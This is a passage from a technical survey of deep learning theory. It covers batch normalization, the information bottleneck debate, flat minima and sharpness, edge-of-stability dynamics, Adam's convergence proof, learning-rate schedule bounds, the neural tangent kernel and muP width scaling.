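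The theorem covers only one added normalization layer at one step, with γ and β held constant, and the factor γ²/σ² helps only when γ is smaller than σ. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also limits the smoothing effect to "certain situations". Santurkar and colleagues left out residual networks because their connections, which add each block's input to its output, bring some of the same benefits. The thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) reports a different account for these networks, in which normalization makes them rely mainly on their shallower paths early in training. The case against covariate shift is also stronger than the case for smoothness, because the noise experiment changed the shift while keeping the normalization, and no experiment in the paper did the same for smoothness.

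Engineers had adopted batch normalization because it reduced the number of training steps, so they kept using it. Although the explanation was mistaken, it led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method and to placing it just before the activation function, where they expected the distribution to be most stable. One of their secondary arguments doesn't depend on covariate shift. Multiplying a normalized layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the layer's output unchanged but divides the weights' gradient by that constant, so weights that have grown large get smaller updates.

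### Compression and the information bottleneck

Another popular explanation concerned generalization. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that a network generalizes by discarding whatever its input contains that does not help predict the label. The theory uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

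Here X is the input, T is the state of a layer, H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, and H(X | T) is the uncertainty left once the layer's state is known. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, identifying one takes 12 bits. A layer with a different state for every input carries all 12 bits, while a layer with only two equally common states carries 1. According to the theory, the best layer minimizes I(X; T) − β I(T; Y), where Y is the label and β sets the weight given to information about the label relative to information about the input. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck.

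Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both quantities during training. Their network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and used the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The network learned a yes-or-no rule on 4,096 binary inputs. To get a finite value for the mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the output fell into. They repeated the training 50 times from different random starts.

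Training appeared to have two phases. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely prevented overfitting in deep learning. They attributed it to the randomness of training on batches. Once the training error is small, the gradient's variation between batches is larger than its average, so the weights wander at random and the layers lose irrelevant detail.

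Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the finding should be verified on larger problems. In their own runs, when the network trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also destroyed information about the label. They attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression, which was supposed to prevent overfitting.

If the information bottleneck theory is right, networks that generalize well should compress whatever their activation function, and compression should disappear when there is no randomness in training. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They first reproduced the original result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and did not fall afterwards, but the network still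 generalized well. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU on MNIST, using larger networks and a different way of estimating mutual information. When they removed the randomness by computing each gradient from the whole training set instead of a batch, the tanh networks still compressed.

A network with a single hidden unit shows why tanh behaves this way. The unit multiplies a random input X by a weight w and outputs tanh(wX). When w is small, all outputs are near 0 and fall into a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins, so the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so the outputs fill only two bins and the information falls to about 1 bit. If weights start small and grow during training, the measured information will therefore rise and then fall. A ReLU output has no upper limit, so the positive outputs keep spreading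 as w grows and the measured information keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues also found networks with all four combinations of compression and generalization.

| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network, most of the data | tanh network, 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network | linear network, 100 inputs and 100 examples |

They did find some truth in the original intuition. When 70 of a linear network's 100 inputs were pure noise, the network lost information about those 70 during training. But this happened while it was fitting the data, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input did not fall.

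While Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response saying that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", together with a ReLU network that did show two phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still found no compression phase.

The rise and fall in the original plots could not have been a change in mutual information, whichever estimator was used. An ordinary network has no randomness once its weights are fixed, and with tanh units, two different inputs almost always produce different states, even if the difference is only in the tenth decimal place. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that the true mutual information is therefore infinite for continuous inputs, and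 for the 4,096 inputs it is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards the constant value. Binning had instead measured how tightly the layer clusters its inputs, since inputs with nearly equal states share a bin.

Goldfeld and colleagues then added a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit, which makes mutual information finite and meaningful. Compression sometimes occurred in these networks, and it tracked the clustering. When they added a penalty on the weight matrices to keep units away from the flat ends of tanh, almost all of the compression disappeared. Test accuracy went from 97% to 98%, and the test loss no longer rose late in training. The penalty may have helped in other ways, and this was one small network, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded only that compression and generalization "may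 not be causally related". This experiment is still better evidence than the four combinations in the table, because it compared the same network on the same task, and the network did at least as well with almost no compression.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen removed the measurement problem in another way, by training networks whose units could take only 256 values. Mutual information can then be computed exactly, without adding bins afterwards. On the original task, the output layer compressed in every case. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Compression in the original network was therefore at least partly real, but it doesn't happen in all networks. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues saw slight compression in a ReLU network with a layer of only two units, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate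 and lost almost no information about the input.

Other studies have not settled the matter. Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that observed compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results. The 2022 dissertation *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* defends the two-phase account and cites studies that saw compression in large image networks on ImageNet and in ReLU networks on MNIST. Compression is especially hard to check in larger networks because the number of samples needed to estimate entropy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) notes. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) still argue for fast fitting followed by slow compression. They found in two settings that compression happens on about the same timescale as double descent and grokking, in which a network starts to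 generalize long after it has fitted its training data. This correlation does not show whether compression causes the delayed improvement.

### Flat minima

The belief that flat minima generalize better has lasted longer than either of these explanations. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little. The usual measure is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface at the current parameters. For a single parameter with loss ½aθ², the sharpness is a, and moving θ 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005a.

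Theory gives good reason to expect flatness to help. Rounding the parameters at a flat minimum does little harm, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, and bounds based on compressed size then guarantee a lower test error. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces this argument to 1990s work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), experiments that compared training methods, for instance by varying the batch size, also found that flatter solutions tended to generalize better.

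In 2017 Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a ReLU network can have very different sharpness while computing exactly the same function. A simple example is the two-weight network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), trained on one example with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so any positive w₁ and w₂ whose product is 1 give a minimum. The sharpness at each minimum is w₁² + w₂².

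| w₁ | w₂ | f(2) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 100.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | about 10,000 |

All three networks compute the same function, so they have the same test error. In larger networks too, multiplying one layer's weights by some number and dividing the next layer's by the same number can make the sharpness arbitrarily high without changing the output. With batch normalization, multiplying a normalized layer's weights by *a* leaves its output unchanged and therefore divides the curvature with respect to those weights by *a*².

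This intervention, done on paper, changes the sharpness but not the function, so generalization stays the same. Sharpness measured this way therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network generalizes. It could still be informative about the networks people actually train, because gradient descent may rarely end up at such lopsided solutions. The definition could also be repaired. Adaptive sharpness, a later measure, changes each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1% takes the product w₁w₂ from 1 to 1.0201 in every row of the table, so the three networks are equally flat by this measure.

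Experiments can test whether any such measure predicts generalization in practice. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image networks with different hyperparameters and calculated over 40 complexity measures for each. They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by generalization gap. An invented example with four networks shows how this works.

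| Network | Learning rate | Width | Measure | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | narrow | 7 | 10 points |
| B | low | wide | 8 | 9 points |
| C | high | narrow | 2 | 6 points |
| D | high | wide | 3 | 5 points |

Kendall's rank correlation is based on whether, in each pair of networks, the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Four of the six pairs agree, and two (A with B, and C with D) disagree. The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A perfect ranking would score 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one about 0.

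The score of 0.33 makes the measure look more useful than it is, because the measure only follows the learning rate, which has the larger effect on the gap in this example. It is right for both pairs that differ only in learning rate (A with C, and B with D) but wrong for both pairs that differ only in width. Jiang and colleagues therefore varied one hyperparameter at a time, calculated a correlation for each, and averaged them. Here the average is 0. They also trained the networks to the same training loss, so that a measure could not score well just by detecting which networks had trained for longer.

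Many measures failed this test. Several measures based on the size of the weights, like the norm-based bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter examined, tended to be higher for networks that generalized better. Measures related to sharpness, especially those that scaled the change in each weight to that weight's size, were among the most successful.

A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail in particular settings. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued that a measure that explains generalization should work in every setting, so they judged each one by its worst setting. By that standard, no measure did better than a coin flip. Even measures with a good average got the direction of the change in generalization wrong for some particular change of hyperparameter, and would have misled an engineer about to make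 that change.

The networks in these two studies were fairly small by later standards. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested larger models, mostly transformers, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They trained some models from scratch on images and fine-tuned others, which were pretrained image and language models, on a new task. They used several versions of adaptive sharpness, so Dinh and colleagues' objection did not apply. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and a higher learning rate went with better generalization in some setups and worse in others. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on test data that differed from the training data.

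This pattern makes sense if the learning rate affects both quantities. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a very sharp minimum, as the example with L = θ² showed, so sharpness depends partly on the learning rate. In a set of networks where high learning rates happen to help, flat minima will appear to generalize better whether or not flatness contributes anything. Testing whether it does requires an experiment that changes flatness directly, because comparing more networks would leave the same problem.

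Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method introduced in 2021, comes close to such an experiment. At each step it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This should steer training away from points with high loss nearby. SAM often improves image classifiers, and supporters of the flat-minima explanation can fairly count that as stronger evidence than any ranking.

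But SAM changes other things about training besides the flatness of the final network. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without such techniques. The sharper networks could also generalize better and give more reliable confidence estimates. When SAM produced a network that was sharper but generalized better, flatness at the end of training can't be the reason it helped. In a simpler experiment with two classes of points, they found that a tighter boundary between the classes could raise the sharpness even when the network classified new points perfectly. They suggest that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed that for two-layer ReLU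 networks, in some settings, certain flattest solutions generalize badly, but methods like SAM still find solutions that generalize well.

Flatness does come with guarantees in a few cases. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) lists bounds for two-layer ReLU networks and for diagonal networks, a simplified linear model. In some of these cases, the flat minima are also the ones with small weights, which limits how complicated the function can be. The paper also notes that these bounds are still sensitive to rescaling and are not tight for arbitrary networks. An engineer can evaluate SAM without this theory by training with and without it and comparing the test error. Designing a better method requires knowing what SAM changes, and low sharpness in the finished network is not a reliable guide to that.

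## Optimization theory and what training runs do

Sharpness has a clearer role during training, where it limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take. In optimization theory, the mathematics of minimizing functions, this limit follows from analyzing a loss with one parameter.

### The stability threshold

The earlier example L = θ², where training diverged once the learning rate passed 1, is one case of a general rule. For a loss of ½ax², which has curvature a, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

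x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa·x(t) = (1 − ηa)·x(t)

For a positive curvature a and learning rate η, the distance to the minimum shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which means that a is below 2/η. Above that threshold, training diverges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20, for which the critical learning rate is 0.1, and learning rates of 0.09 and 0.11.

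| Learning rate | 2/η | Factor per step | Distance after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 |

A quadratic loss with many parameters can have a different curvature in each of its main directions, and gradient descent moves along each direction independently. With curvatures of 20 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.11, the distance from the minimum shrinks by 11% per step in the flatter direction but grows by 20% per step in the steeper one, so the run diverges. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate.

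Standard convergence proofs extend this rule to losses that are not quadratic. They assume that the sharpness never exceeds some number ℓ and use a result called the descent lemma:

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ L(θ(t)) − ½η(2 − ηℓ)·‖∇L(θ(t))‖²

If η is below 2/ℓ, every step lowers the loss until the gradient reaches zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/ℓ, which Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, describe as a popular criterion for choosing a learning rate.

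### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of real networks throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set, to avoid noise from random batches. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of 0.01, its sharpness threshold was 200.

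The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic, the run would have diverged, but here the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200, while the loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues called the rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the regime that follows it the edge of stability.

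They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures on CIFAR-10, in a transformer trained on text, and in standard image networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. To test whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. They also tested momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On a quadratic, one common form of momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction carried over, and the network's sharpness levelled off there.

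An engineer could try to satisfy the convergence proofs by using a learning rate small enough to stay below the threshold. Cohen and colleagues calculated how many steps this would take for a VGG image network with batch normalization. When they trained it with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate that stayed stable throughout would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16. Resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness also performed clearly worse than a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

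The descent lemma is still true, but training at any reasonable speed violates its condition. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes a similar gap between theory and practice for proofs that gradient descent finds nearly the lowest possible loss in very large networks. Networks often do well even when the conditions of those proofs fail.

The exact threshold applies only to full-batch training. With ordinary batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, but larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower.

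### Why the oscillations do not grow forever

A loss with two parameters, x and s, shows how a run can survive above the threshold:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − 2s

Here s is the curvature in the x direction, and the term −2s imitates progressive sharpening by making the loss fall as s rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20 and each step of gradient descent makes two changes:

x → (1 − 0.1s)·x

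s → s + 0.1·(2 − ½x²)

While x is close to zero, s rises by about 0.2 per step. Once s passes 20, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step, by 10% when s is 21. When x is more than 2 away from zero, s falls, by 0.25 per step at a distance of 3. Once s drops below 20, the swings in x shrink and the cycle begins again. A quadratic approximation misses this feedback because it treats the curvature as a constant.

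Damian and colleagues showed that the same feedback, which they call self-stabilization, is a general property of gradient descent. They expanded the loss to third order, one order further than the classical analysis. When the parameters are a distance x from the centre of the oscillation along the steepest direction, the extra term in the gradient is ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Each step therefore lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and the effect strengthens as the oscillation grows. Over time, gradient descent roughly follows the path it would take if it were constrained to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η.

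Their equations closely tracked the loss, the sharpness and the distance from this path in two small image networks and a two-layer transformer. The analysis allows only one direction to be unstable at a time, and some runs with a different loss function needed a more general version of the equations. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with the sharpness just below the threshold.

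In real networks, several directions usually reach the threshold, and their oscillations interact in complicated and often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to follow each swing and calculated the average path instead. For one unstable direction, this path, the central flow, is

dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w)]

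where w stands for the parameters, S for the sharpness and σ² for the average squared size of the oscillation. Without the last term, this is gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would take with extremely small steps. Cohen and colleagues did not fit σ² to the measured oscillations. They solved for the one value that keeps the sharpness from rising past 2/η. In the two-parameter example this gives σ² = 4, which matches the balance point at a distance of 2.

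They tested their equation, the central flow, on six kinds of small network, including a ResNet, a transformer and Mamba, a newer design for sequences. The image networks learned from part of CIFAR-10 and the others from an artificial sorting task. Starting from the same parameters, the central flow and the real optimizer generally stayed close together, whereas gradient flow moved much further from the optimizer. The central flow also accurately predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. These are average-case predictions, like those physicists make, about whole training runs of familiar kinds of network.

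The match gets worse at high learning rates, after very large spikes and in networks with ReLU. It is also often worse with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. The derivation is informal and does not cover momentum or training on batches. Computing the flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks, and they present it as a way to understand optimizers rather than a way to train networks.

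No one has fully explained why sharpness rises in the first place. Damian and colleagues assume the rise, and the central flow takes it from the measured loss surface. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness rose less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved that this rise, called progressive sharpening, occurs in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, but still have no quantitative explanation for it in realistic networks.

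### Adam's convergence proof

Most large models train with Adam or a close variant. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published the method in 2015, and Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, put its citations at nearly 250,000. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

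It then moves the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives larger steps to parameters whose gradients are usually small.

Kingma and Ba's original paper included a convergence proof for a setting in which a new loss function arrives at every step, much as a new batch does in training. They claimed that Adam's average regret per step goes to zero, where regret is the total loss so far minus the total for the best fixed choice of parameters. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019, first published in 2018) identified an error in the proof. The proof assumed that the effective learning rate η/√v never rises, but in Adam it can, because v shrinks once a large gradient has faded from the average.

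Their counterexample has one parameter x, confined to the range from −1 to 1, and loss functions whose slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. If C is 3, the three functions add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once v has settled into its cycle, the methods move x by these amounts, in units of the learning rate and ignoring ε:

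| Slope | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.00 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | −1.00 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The large slope raises v in the same step, which reduces that slope's effect. v is lower again in the next two steps, so the small slopes have more influence than they should. As a result, Adam moves to x = 1, the worst point in the range. AMSGrad, the correction proposed by Reddi and colleagues, divides by the largest v seen so far, so the effective learning rate cannot rise and x moves in the right direction.

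Adam can still fail when β₂ is much higher than 0.1, as it is in practice. Reddi and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Heilman and Mohanty later extended the result to every choice of β₁ and β₂, with slopes no larger than 3, and to other optimizers, including the newer Muon.

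*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) identified a flaw in AMSGrad's own proof as well, and repaired it for some settings. In preliminary experiments, Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad did as well as Adam or better. If the failure in the counterexample were common in practice, AMSGrad should have clearly outperformed Adam, giving engineers a strong reason to switch. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used, despite its weaker guarantees.

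One reason the counterexample matters so little may be that its problem is chosen after Adam's settings, to make Adam fail with those settings. Later proofs, which Heilman and Mohanty summarize, start with the problem and show that Adam then converges for some settings of β₁ and β₂. Engineers also start with a problem and tune the settings to it.

Training also does not require convergence. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that Adam and related methods, including AMSGrad, fail to converge if the learning rate does not shrink to zero. Real runs end after a fixed number of steps, and GPT-3 and Llama 2 finished with the learning rate still at 10% of its peak.

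The central flow better describes what this kind of optimizer does during a run. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp's oscillations move it towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equations, the simulated path entered regions of higher curvature, where the steps were smaller and the loss fell more slowly. Adam's convergence theorems, even the correct ones, did not reveal this mechanism.

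### A convex bound that predicts learning-rate schedules

Older optimization theory has had at least one practical success with language models, involving the schedule by which the learning rate changes over a run. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve. A newer one, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly. Engineers found both schedules almost entirely by experiment.

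Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared them with a bound for convex losses. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, unlike a neural network's. Suppose that training starts at a distance D from the minimum and that the typical size of a gradient is at most G. After T steps, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by no more than

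A/γ + γB

where γ is the base learning rate, which multiplies the whole schedule, and A and B depend on the schedule. A larger γ covers the distance sooner but adds more error from noisy steps. If the learning rate is constant, A = D²/(2T) and B = G²(1 + H)/2, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1). The best choice is γ = √(A/B), and the bound is then DG·√((1 + H)/T). H grows like the logarithm of T, so at 50,000 steps √(1 + H) is about 3.5. With a cooldown of a fixed proportion of the run, the logarithm disappears from the bound.

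Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound over the course of a run, and its shape closely matched the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the drop during cooldown. The best γ was about twice as large for cosine as for WSD and fell in proportion to 1/√T, as other teams had already measured. A standard bound on the best loss so far, rather than on the loss at the last step, did not resemble real curves.

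Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose settings for new runs. They trained models of 124 million and 210 million parameters with a WSD schedule designed for 50,000 steps, then extended training to 100,000 or 200,000 steps. A longer run needs a lower learning rate, but the early steps had already used a higher one. They calculated from the bound that the rate should be multiplied by 0.525 for the rest of a doubled run and by 0.375 for the rest of a quadrupled one. This lowered the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged. They estimated that the unadjusted runs would have needed 6% and 7.25% more training to reach the same loss. The gain is no bigger than the chance variation in Shazeer's short runs, but it appeared for both model sizes and both lengths.

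The bound also predicted that switching from a 20% cooldown to a steady decline over the whole run would multiply the best learning rate by e^0.7, or about 2. Schaipp and colleagues trained the smaller model with many combinations of learning rate and cooldown length, and the best rates matched the predicted curve almost perfectly. The steady decline reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown. An engineer using the predicted rate could have got this improvement without a second search for the learning rate.

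The theory assumes plain gradient descent on batches, but these models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the bound cannot explain differences between optimizers. Schaipp and colleagues also confirmed the cooldown effect with plain gradient descent on ImageNet. They say they cannot explain why convex theory fits a non-convex problem. One clue from their simulations is that the sudden drop shows up clearly only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero during training.

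The bound is useful in practice because D and G cancel out in a comparison of two schedules for the same network. They may not cancel when the network changes, so the bound does not give the right learning rate for a wider network.

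## Infinitely wide networks and the rule for transferring learning rates

Widening a network is one of the main ways to make a model larger, but it can change which learning rate works best. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues widened small image classifiers from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network performed very badly on the widest, or made training diverge. Finding the right rate by trial would mean training the large model many times, which is too expensive for models with billions of parameters. The best-known way to avoid this expense came from theorists studying networks with infinitely many units in every layer.

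### Why theorists let width go to infinity

Very wide networks are easier to analyze because the peculiarities of any one unit stop mattering, so theorists can describe a layer by its statistics. Physicists simplify gases in the same way when they derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and the law works well for the air in a room. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a random weight, where n is the width. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and by the central limit theorem the sum has a typical size of √n times the size of a weight. Random initial weights of size about 1/√n therefore keep the sum's typical size near 1 at any width, and this is roughly the standard way to initialize a network.

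To describe training as well, theorists approximate the network by a straight line in its parameters, starting from their initial values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output rather than of the loss. The approximation is still a complicated function of the input x, but training it is just linear regression. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent changes the prediction for x by

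−η Σ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much correcting the prediction for one input also moves the prediction for another. If the prediction for x₁ is too high by 0.5, K(x, x₁) is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, that error lowers the prediction for x by 0.1.

In an ordinary network, the slopes change as the parameters move, so K changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change disappears as the layers become infinitely wide. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the result for a fully connected network, where K converges, up to any fixed training time, to a constant kernel that depends only on the number of layers.

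To see why, consider a two-layer network whose output is 1/√n times the sum of the contributions of its n units. With 10,000 units, the multiplier is 0.01. If every unit's contribution changes by 0.01 in the right direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. In a wider network, each unit has to change less to produce the same change in output, so the straight-line approximation fits better.

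In this limit, theorists can calculate a trained network's predictions without training it. With squared error and very small training steps, these predictions match those of kernel regression, a standard statistical method. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can also accurately predict a linearized network's average test error, rather than only bound it, from the network's kernel and the structure of the data. The same formulas reproduce double descent and help explain why such networks tend to learn simple functions.

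### Where real networks beat their kernels

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) gives an efficient way to compute the kernel exactly for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and proves that a sufficiently wide trained network is equivalent to its kernel. On CIFAR-10, the kernel was 10% more accurate than earlier methods of its type but 6% less accurate than the corresponding finite-width network, even with the network's batch normalization and similar aids removed.

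Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found realistic cases where more data would widen that gap. They measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows, and real networks had significantly better exponents than their kernels. If one method's error falls as the number of examples to the power −0.5 and another's to the power −0.25, then 16 times as much data cuts the first error to a quarter and the second only to a half. Vyas and colleagues also computed the kernel from a network that had already trained on a fixed number of examples, but its exponent was still worse than the real network's. In real networks, the kernel kept changing through most of training.

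The gap exists mainly because the infinite-width network does not learn features. After training, its units respond to an image almost exactly as they did at their random start, and only the way their outputs are combined has changed. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Lavie and colleagues note that depth can become irrelevant as a result, since a fully connected ReLU network of any depth behaves like a shallow one in the lazy limit. The linear approximation may be more accurate for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to it when engineers train them further on a new task.

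### A limit in which features change

The lazy behaviour depends on the factor 1/√n in front of the output. If the factor is 1/n instead, every unit in the 10,000-unit network must change by about 1 to move the output by 1, since 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1. The same is true at any width, so the infinite network learns features. Theorists call this the rich or feature-learning regime.

The size of the output multiplier also matters in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 ReLU units learns to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier, the 200 units turned during training until they clustered around the directions of the three units in the other network. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss still fell but the units hardly moved.

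Several groups worked out the 1/n limit for two-layer networks around 2018. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to networks of any depth in 2021. They wrote each layer's initial weight size and learning rate as a constant times a power of the width, then asked which powers keep training stable without making it trivial as the width grows. Every acceptable choice led either to the lazy regime or to feature learning. The maximal update parameterization (muP, also written μP) is their name for the choice that changes features in every layer as much as possible while keeping training stable.

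*Tensor Programs V* shows what goes wrong without it, using a network with one input, n linear hidden units and one output. The output is V · U times the input, where U holds the incoming weights and V the outgoing ones. In the standard setup, the entries of U start at about 1 and those of V at about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds cU to V and cV to U, where c depends on the data. The new product then includes c(U · U), which is about cn, and c(V · V), which is about c. The output therefore jumps by about 257c at width 256 and 4,097c at width 4,096.

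Dividing the learning rate by n would stop the blow-up, but then U would hardly change, and the network would be lazy again. Under muP, the entries of V start at about 1/n, and the learning rate is n for U and 1/n for V. Each layer then contributes about c to the change in the output, so the total change is about 2c at any width.

### The scaling rules, from width 256 to 4,096

The rules are different for Adam, because Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. Consider a unit that adds up n inputs of size about 1. If every weight moves by 0.004 in the direction of its input, the sum changes by about 1 when n is 256 and by about 16 when n is 4,096. To keep the change at about 1, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n, reaching 0.00025 when n is 4,096.

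The table applies this to a network 16 times wider. The starting values are invented, and "size" means the standard deviation of the random initial weights.

| Weights | Rule for size | Rule for learning rate | Size, 256 → 4,096 | Learning rate, 256 → 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | 1 → 1 | 0.004 → 0.004 |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | 0.0625 → 0.0156 | 0.004 → 0.00025 |
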